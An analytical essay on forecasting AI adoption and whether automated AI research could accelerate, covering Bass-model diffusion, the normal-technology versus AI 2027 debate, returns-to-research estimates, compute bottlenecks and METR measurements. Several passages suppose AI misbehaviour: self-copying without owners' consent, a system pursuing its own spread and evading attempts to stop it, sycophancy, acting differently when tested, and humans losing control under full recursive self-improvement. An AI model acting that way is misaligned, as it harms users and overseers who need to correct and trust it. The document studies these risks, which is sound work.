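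The epidemic equation fits all the same. Each infected machine sent copies to internet addresses picked at random. The number of copies in circulation was proportional to the share of vulnerable machines already infected, P, and the chance that a copy reached a vulnerable machine without the worm was proportional to 1 − P. Multiplying the two gives

dP/dt = KP(1 − P),

which is Mansfield's equation for firms imitating one another, with K in place of n. Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), fitted this curve to hourly counts of the worm's probes at one site and got a K of about 1.8 per hour. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, that implies a peak of roughly 2,700 infections a minute, reasonably close to the measured rate. The equivalent figure for ChatGPT in the Pew data was between 0.45 and 0.64 per year.

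The equation fits the worm's spread because it assumes random meetings, and the worm's author wrote random meetings into the program. Mansfield had to make the same assumption about firms, although firms don't meet at random. Nothing in the equation refers to a choice, so an S-curve in the number of AI users is not evidence that people are choosing AI. The second assumption of the Bass model is that a person or an organisation decides each adoption. To find out whether that assumption has failed, a forecaster has to look at individual installations.

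Microsoft had released a patch about a month before Code Red, and the worm could not infect machines whose owners had installed it. People's choices, or their neglect, therefore set M, even though they played no part in the individual infections.

A comparable AI case would be a system that installs copies of itself on computers without their owners' agreement. AI features added to a search engine or word processor in an update are different, because a company decided to add them and each user can still ignore them, even if users didn't ask for them. A model that treats the company as the adopter and measures use separately handles this case well enough.

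### Three kinds of cause

The Code Red worm spread itself without having any goals. It picked addresses and sent copies of itself to them, and it would have kept doing so whether or not it infected anyone. Self-driven adoption of AI can also have mundane causes, though people who hear about it often imagine a system that wants to spread.

In the most mundane case, developers use AI to promote AI. A company may have a model write its advertisements, answer sales enquiries or program its next product. The model's outputs cause adoption, but people chose that purpose and can abandon it.

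A system may also learn a tendency that nobody asked for. If training rewards answers that users like, a model may pick up habits that keep people coming back. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, is a plausible example, and Narayanan and Kapoor list its harmful effects among the social consequences of chatbots that surprised most observers. Such a habit can spread a product without the model aiming to spread it.

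Finally, a system may pursue its own spread, choosing actions because it expects them to bring more users or copies. This is the only one of the three causes that requires the system to have goals. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), rejects the idea of AI as an agent in determining its own future. If they are right, that rules out this cause but not the other two.

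A single conversation can't show whether a chatbot that advises a firm to buy more AI is following its developer's instructions, repeating a fixed habit, or pursuing its own spread. Researchers could first remove any instruction from the developer to promote its products. If the advice stops, the instruction was the cause. If it continues, they could create a situation in which a different action would increase AI use more. A system with a fixed habit would keep giving the same advice, while one pursuing its own spread would tend to switch to the other action. This experiment is hard to run because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

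The cause of a rise in q hardly matters for this year's forecast, since an extra 0.1 brings in the same number of users whatever produced it, but it matters more for later years. A developer can end a promotion in a day and can train a habit out of the next model, although it may not want to if the habit is profitable. A system pursuing its own spread might look for ways around attempts to stop it, and past values of p and q would then be a poor guide to future ones.

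### Whether the limits lie outside the system

The main dispute about AI's spread is over feedback, meaning how strongly p, q and M respond to C in the extended equation. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effects into four stages. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn them into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and only the first takes place in a laboratory. Speeding up the first stage moves the delay to the next one. They intend their thesis to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

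In the equation, this means that C can rise quickly while p, q and M hardly change, at least when N measures serious use rather than trials. The link from capability to adoption is weak, so any loop that passes through it has a small gain. Narayanan's keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), offers some evidence. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Capability rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds every time on the same task, rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. If firms are waiting for reliability, a rising capability index will overstate how much their reasons to adopt have changed.

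The AI Futures Project replies that self-improvement changes the limits. It expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, within 2 to 10 years of 2025, and to emerge with abilities that make calculations based on today's systems irrelevant. The progress that needs no outside users, a, would then rise with C instead of staying constant, because the laboratories' own models would do the research. p, q and M, which barely respond to capability now, would respond strongly once C is high enough, because AI could help with the work and the politics of removing obstacles.

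The essay's claim that the boldest adopters set the pace is a criticism of N. The Bass equation counts every adopter equally, but a few thousand researchers who use AI to improve AI may matter more for C than hundreds of millions of people asking about recipes. The criticism is sound for capability, but there is less support for the claim that bold adopters set the pace for everyone else. The AI Futures Project points to doctors' wide use of ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before, so the survey gives little evidence that bold doctors were leading the rest to do the same.

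The disagreement is partly about which limits a more capable AI system could remove. The keynote's clearest example of a limit is the clinical trial, which may need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. No improvement in a model's design makes a patient's disease progress faster. But the keynote also lists connecting AI to existing computer systems and collecting the unwritten knowledge of doctors and lawyers, and a sufficiently capable system might do that work itself. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about self-driving cars. They took decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current systems learn from data, and later systems need not face it.

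So the case for outside limits is strong when the limit is elapsed time or physical events, but much weaker when it is work that has to be done. Laws and regulations fall in between. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that laboratories have strong incentives to get their systems permitted and adopted, but argues that people are too quick to assume competitive pressure will overcome court cases, legal compliance and political opposition. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they need robots and refitted factories, but doesn't think these barriers are insurmountable.

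The two camps also expect different shapes of change. *What will be left for us to work on?* defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", with RSI as the example. The AI Futures Project instead expects growth that becomes very fast but stays continuous, which it compares to the slopes of Mount Everest. A forecaster who waited for a sudden jump could miss that whole scenario. A loop gain that rises past 1 is a better test because it doesn't require a jump.

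### What each side has conceded

In the 2025 clarification, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why their original essay had said so little about RSI. They don't think it would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome bottlenecks outside the system, and they thought the field was nowhere near achieving it. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if RSI is achieved.

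They also wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's view of the thesis, since it concerns what happens after capabilities improve. It follows that no benchmark record or mathematical proof by an AI system counts against the thesis. They call it "almost tautological" and a very weak claim, so it is hard to refute but gives a forecaster few numbers to work with.

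The two sides then agreed on something closer to a test. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the two Princeton researchers and three *AI 2027* authors define strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning new tasks and working without supervision. All five agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries handing over tasks gradually. They also agree that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. The view could still hold if strong AGI takes longer.

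In November 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The two groups make similar predictions for the next few years, so ordinary adoption in 2026 supports neither of them. Kapoor and colleagues report that participants in a two-day workshop looked for strongly held near-term disagreements and found none. A footnote adds that the *AI 2027* authors think AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives, so a surprise could come before those dates.

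By 2026, Narayanan's argument depended less on RSI being far away. *What will be left for us to work on?* says that RSI is achievable in the laboratory, but treats RSI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate things, none of which implies another. It also points out that people use the term "RSI" so loosely that it could cover both a program that tries many small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, and a system that replaced the worldwide community of AI researchers.

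In a later post about an Anthropic chart of how far the company has automated its own AI development, Narayanan argues that automating every task in a job still leaves the work between tasks. That work is hard to specify and remains a human bottleneck. He thinks people could lose control at "full RSI", a closed loop with too few points for human oversight, and that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. This concession concerns control of AI development and doesn't commit him to expecting rapid adoption in the wider economy.

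People closer to the industry think the question may come up soon. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has put the chance of reaching the RSI threshold by 2028 at 60 percent. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added forecasts of coding automation based on revenue and on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the people using it. Neither measure counts users, which fits the project's view that the important adoption happens inside the laboratories.

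A normal adoption curve would not settle every question about AI either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer a critic who accepts that the economic data look normal so far but thinks AI's emerging abilities make its risks fundamentally different. Both could be true, since a technology could spread along an ordinary S-curve and still be unusually dangerous.

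It is better to keep two forecasts and attach a probability to each than to average them. If p, q and M stay nearly flat as C rises, the baseline is about right, and if they turn sharply upward at some level of C, it is far too low. A curve halfway between describes neither case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does take a middle view, that diffusion will be fast but not instant. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the two worldviews rest on different causal claims and don't mix well, and that if they are wrong they will probably be wrong wholesale.

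Waiting for strong AGI would also be a poor way to choose between the two views, because a forecast of adoption is most useful before strong AGI arrives. The delay between a capability's release and its routine use outside the AI companies should give an earlier indication. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT's thinking models were released, under 1 percent of users used them on a given day. If later capabilities of similar difficulty and price reach routine use in steadily less time, adoption is becoming more responsive to capability, as the AI Futures Project expects. If the delay stays the same while the models improve enormously, Narayanan and Kapoor describe adoption better.

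## Testing the research loop: when it would accelerate

The AI Futures Project expects the laboratories' own models to take over AI research and so raise *a*, the yearly progress that doesn't depend on outside users. The boost will fade unless each improvement leads to enough extra research to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

### How better software adds researchers

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of an AI system that can do a researcher's job. If the copies find a way to do the same work with half the computation, the same chips can run 200,000 copies. The larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner, which makes room for still more copies without the laboratory buying chips or hiring anyone. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI reached expert level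 at research and cost about as much to run as it does today, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

Older technologies also had such loops. For example, engineers have used computers to design better computer chips. But people still did most of the work, so a better chip sped up only part of the process. The software loop also avoids the years of manufacturing and construction that a new generation of chips requires. In most models of the loop, researchers therefore hold computing power fixed and examine whether software progress alone could keep accelerating. They call that outcome a software intelligence explosion.

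Diminishing returns slow the loop. Researchers can discover only once that removing duplicated text from training data helps, and later improvements tend to be harder to find. In farming, computer chips and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply, and let Q be all the research done so far. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times A doubles when Q doubles once:

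A ∝ Q^r.

If r is 1.5, doubling Q multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If r is 0.7, it multiplies efficiency by about 1.6. Once AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, the research done each year is proportional to efficiency:

dQ/dt ∝ A ∝ Q^r.

Now compare one doubling of Q with the next. The later doubling takes twice as much research, because Q starts from twice the level. The workforce doing that research is 2^r times as productive. The later doubling therefore takes

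2/2^r = 2^(1−r)

times as long as the earlier one, which is less than 1 only if r is greater than 1. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten | Efficiency after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 78 months | 30 years | 128 times |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 1,024 times |
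| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 0.5 months | 3.3 years | 32,768 times |

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, infinitely many doublings take 12/(1 − 2^(−0.5)), or about 41 months, in total. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before, so efficiency keeps rising without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls.

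Both r and loop gain have a threshold at 1, but growth settles when loop gain is below 1 and only slows when r is below 1. The case of r = 0.7 shows that even complete automation of research doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates but not when it starts. If the first doubling took 6 months instead of 12, every time in the table would be halved.

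### Why growth stops short of infinity

At r = 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. This happens only because the equation assumes that every improvement takes effect instantly, which fits infinitely many rounds of research into the last few weeks. Suppose instead that the laboratory can put improvements to use only every three months, about the length of a large training run. With the same r and initial pace, cumulative research after 42 months is about 40 times its starting level, and efficiency is about 255 times its starting level. That research total nearly doubles in the next three months and more than doubles in the three after that, but it remains finite.

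A theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the exact condition on how quickly the generation time, the length of one round, must shrink for growth to reach infinity by a fixed date. The lengths of the rounds must add up to a finite total, while the gains add up without limit. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many fit in that time. But if the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total is infinite, and growth can't reach infinity by any fixed date, however large the gain per round. The same is true if rounds have any minimum length.

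The theorem doesn't rule out a very large acceleration. The same paper describes a plausible course in which AI first shortens the rounds, so the growth rate climbs from its human-paced level. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth continues at a steady but much higher percentage rate. Capability finally levels off near a ceiling, completing another S-curve. The ceiling could come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, or the available training data. Forecasters can't infer its height from past returns, though it matters far more to them than whether the equation contains an infinity.

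The simple equation also assumes that any number of researchers can work at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test changes in sequence. Training runs have the same problem, since each step of the computation depends on the one before. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating one another's work. They can share code and results more easily than people can, but copies of one model tend to overlook the same things.

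Trammell therefore adds a variable to the model for how quickly technology raises the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel. If that number rises as fast as the AI workforce, r > 1 is still enough for an explosion. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely, even if r is above 1. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion in this model.

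### What history suggests about r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative research doubled twice, r would be 1.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the main estimates and adds one. The others come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Ege Erdil and colleagues.

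| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only one has a range entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

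The ranges understate the uncertainty, because researchers disagree about both growth rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly efficiency growth from 1.5-fold, for the first stage of training at small scale, to 10-fold, for the whole process of building a model. Staff at leading laboratories has grown roughly 2.4-fold a year. If staff were the only research input, r would be between about 0.5 and 2.6, and a middle estimate of 3-fold efficiency growth would give 1.3.

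Research depends on computing power as well as staff. The world's stock of AI chips has grown by about 3.3-fold a year, and laboratories use many of them for experiments. If experimental computing power grew as fast as the total stock and counted for half of research input, the middle estimate of r would fall from 1.3 to about 1.1. This correction points to the main objection to the argument, which is that laboratories made their past gains with more chips every year, while the model assumes that their supply will stop growing.

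### Whether labour can replace computing power

Laboratories need chips to test ideas as well as to run AI researchers. If experiments are the scarce input, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here, σ is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of computing power to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is 2, a 10 percent rise in relative wages leads to roughly 20 percent more computing power per worker. If σ is 0, the firm needs computing power and labour in fixed proportions, like a taxi company that needs one driver per car.

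In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the condition for acceleration in each case, with the number of chips fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r must exceed 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's share of research input must exceed 1 |
| Below 1 | Research must become easier as it advances |

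In the middle case, if labour accounts for half of research input, r has to exceed 2, and the corrected middle estimate of 1.1 is far below that. When σ is below 1, the condition is so strong that if it were met, even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Research could still speed up greatly for a time if σ is below 1. If labour and computing power start with equal weight in the standard formula, unlimited labour can speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This limit is 2 if σ is 0.5 and 512 if σ is 0.9. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a σ of about 0.83 and gets a limit of about 30. A thirtyfold acceleration would be extraordinary, even if computing power then stopped the explosion.

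Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that time, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. With computing power and labour as the two inputs, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that one can easily be substituted for the other.

The other version of their analysis replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments takes more computing power than before because the models have grown. Better software doesn't offset this, because laboratories use the same efficiency gains to train a more advanced model, which the experiments then have to match. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically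 indistinguishable from 0, the fixed-proportions case.

The two results point to opposite conclusions, and neither rests on good data. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of what training used, for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed, the second result could be badly wrong, because their assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

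The disagreement is about whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they do, clever researchers can manage with few chips, and the first version is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues point out that laboratories can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve this. But some improvements that work at small scale fail at large scale, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how often. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate depends on less reliable data than most people realise, and that researchers would now learn more from controlled experiments than from further analysis of old figures.

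### Efficiency and capability

So far, we have assumed that doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. Tadepalli objects that this treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip yields on those tasks. With the numbers of chips and people fixed, neither can produce an explosion alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that only people can do still hold back the research. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, so the AI workforce never grows. An explosion requires the returns to research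 effort to exceed 1 for each kind of progress.

The baseline figure for efficiency is its growth rate divided by that of research staff, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. (Both are continuous yearly rates, so 0.86 means growth of about 2.4-fold a year.) The relevant measure is the efficiency of running a model, not training it, because running efficiency determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a benchmark score would give a much higher figure, but it also reflects better hardware and possibly subsidised prices. The estimate Tadepalli weights most heavily removes the effect of hardware and leaves an improvement of about 3.2-fold a year.

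Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from a model's time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at tasks of that length 50 percent of the time. A longer horizon implies that a larger share of the work is automated, given how working hours divide between short and long tasks. On the baseline figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The returns for capability are 3.45 after subtracting the part of the trend that came from more computing power.

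The 60 percent figure depends on only 96 benchmark tasks, and it may well be too high because none of them takes a person months, as real research projects can. But even at the bottom of Tadepalli's range for how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, with the other inputs unchanged, the returns for capability would still be about 1.4, and efficiency would remain the weaker of the two.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent, only progress in efficiency was too slow, and in 7 percent, only progress in capability was. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of draws, which makes it the more likely bottleneck. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are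 rough and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The model also counts AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

The analysis is more useful as a guide to which news should change a forecast. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none. The share of draws with an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. In this model, reports that AI has become cheaper to run are therefore more informative than reports that it can complete longer tasks, though the latter get far more attention.

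### Tasks that hold back the rest

The argument about hard-to-automate tasks is simplest when the tasks must be done in sequence. Suppose a research project takes ten months and AI cuts nine of them to almost nothing. The remaining month's work still takes a month, so research is at most ten times faster, however much better AI gets at the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process comes to account for most of its cost. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same mechanism in the economy as a whole. As the number of AI workers grows, each additional one matters less because the tasks that only people can do have become the constraint.

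The ten-month example assumes that the remaining month never shrinks. If AI learns to do half of that month's work, the limit on the speedup rises from ten times to twenty. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, which is what Tadepalli's returns for capability measure. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that explosive growth could in principle occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. However, Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will matter.

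Uneven progress might also produce a temporary acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe two procedures that use computing power, where AI can improve only one. If each uses half the total, eliminating the first one's share only halves the computing power needed. Some improvements also have clear limits. Code that already gets 50 percent of a chip's possible performance can at most become twice as fast. AI will probably help most where a computer can easily check the result, so laboratories could see several months of very rapid progress on those parts of the research and then slow down. A forecaster who extrapolated from those months would badly overestimate later progress.

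### Feedback from other kinds of research

Progress in one field also helps others, so fields that could not accelerate alone can sometimes accelerate together. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI software raises the rate of further software progress by 0.7 percent, and the same holds for chip design. Alone, each field's percentage growth would slow down. If a 1 percent improvement in either field also raises the other's rate of progress by 0.4 percent, then when both improve by 1 percent, each progresses 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 percent faster, enough for percentage growth to accelerate.

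Davidson, Halperin and colleagues generalise this to a network of many research fields and add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. As before, infinite growth is unrealistic, but it is striking how little automation the simulation needs outside software. In the simplest version of the theory, AI has to take over only 13 percent of tasks for growth to become explosive. But that version assumes a σ of exactly 1 between the work of people and AI, so the tasks left to people never become a hard limit.

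The loops outside software are slower but may be stronger. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgements rather than estimates from data, and they don't include a date.

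### From faster research to wider use

An acceleration in AI research wouldn't necessarily make AI more useful to a hospital or an accounting firm. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow ones to improve. Software might become thousands of times more efficient while AI remained poor at work where success is hard to check or good data are scarce. In the extended Bass equation, p, q and M depend on broad capability, so the adoption curve could stay almost flat even while algorithms improved explosively.

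The loop could also accelerate before AI research is completely automated. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since companies launched coding agents, and they see signs that it has been rising. In a 2026 note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They are least sure how much a better model speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is the link behind the 9 percent estimate.

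## Testing the research loop: what AI now contributes

It is hard to observe how much a better model speeds up the search for better algorithms, because most of that search happens inside a few companies that publish little about it. Outsiders have to infer the speedup from measures such as lines of code, test scores, hours saved and the pace of AI progress itself, and the measures that are easiest to collect are mostly the weakest evidence.

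### Code written by AI

Laboratories often report how much of their code AI writes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure of 50 percent for new code at Google. This share can rise without any more research getting done, for example if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one. And once AI writes nearly all the code, the share would barely rise even if researchers could do ten times as much.

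The amount of finished code has no such ceiling. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before.

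A simple model shows how eight times as much code can yield only two or three times as much research. Suppose research output depends equally on coding and other work, in the form √(code × other work). Eight times the code with the same other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. If coding has a weight of only a quarter, research output rises by a factor of 8^(1/4), or about 1.7.

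Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The assumption of equal quality looks especially doubtful, because a small improvement that wasn't worth an afternoon of a programmer's time may be worth a two-minute request to an agent. The extra code therefore probably includes many low-value changes. Ordinary software firms show a similar gap between code written and software released.

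### Time horizons

A benchmark tests whether a model can do the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon will complete most tasks that take a person ten minutes and very few that take a week.

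The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. If that growth continued, models would reach 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, by late 2027.

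METR needed new tasks to measure horizons this long. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that even an expanded set was nearly saturated by February. When a model passes almost every task, its estimated horizon depends on a few of the hardest ones.

The new tasks still have answers that software can check, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Laboratories improve their models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL works best when a program can grade the attempts, so models improve fastest on the kinds of tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark. Even in programming, work can pass an automatic check without being good. A METR note from March 2026 found that the people who maintain the software would reject many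 code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark.

METR's researchers also tried tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

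Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted later results on four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them: time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was two straight lines with a jump between them, one for ordinary models and one, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, when AI agents were still poor at research. A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress with almost no help from AI in doing the research.

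### How much time AI saves

Researchers can also measure whether people work faster with AI, most easily by asking them. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they remembered an earlier experiment.

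In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from large open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown is out of date because it measured the tools of early 2025, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up. METR raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where it criticised the company for relying on a staff survey that also had a small sample and coarse questions.

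METR's February 2026 update reports that newer models speed up programmers materially, but that its trial can no longer measure by how much. Some programmers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the true benefit was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Others had begun running several agents at once. Suppose a programmer gives three agents one task each, every task would take an hour by hand, and all three agents finish after 90 minutes. A trial that times each task would record a 50 percent slowdown, even though the programmer completed three hours of work in an hour and a half.

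### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Writing code faster helps a laboratory only if the ideas it tests are worthwhile. Choosing good ideas matters more if computing power for experiments is the scarce input, as many economists suspect. A researcher who gets the same answer from half as many experiments has in effect doubled the computing power the laboratory has for experiments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results, using eight open-ended AI research problems. The same coding agent carried out the experiments for every model, so models that were better at programming gained no advantage. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on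 each.

Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores at about a thirtieth of the cost. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as they did, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

The models' final scores show no such break and kept doubling every 14.6 months. The two results are compatible if scores rise slowly with extra computing power. Suppose an expert reaches 50 points after 40 chip-hours, and a model reaches 50 points after 17 chip-hours but only 52 by the end. The model is 2.3 times as efficient but has barely beaten the expert. A laboratory short of chips would still value the saving, but the result doesn't show that AI finds much better methods than people do.

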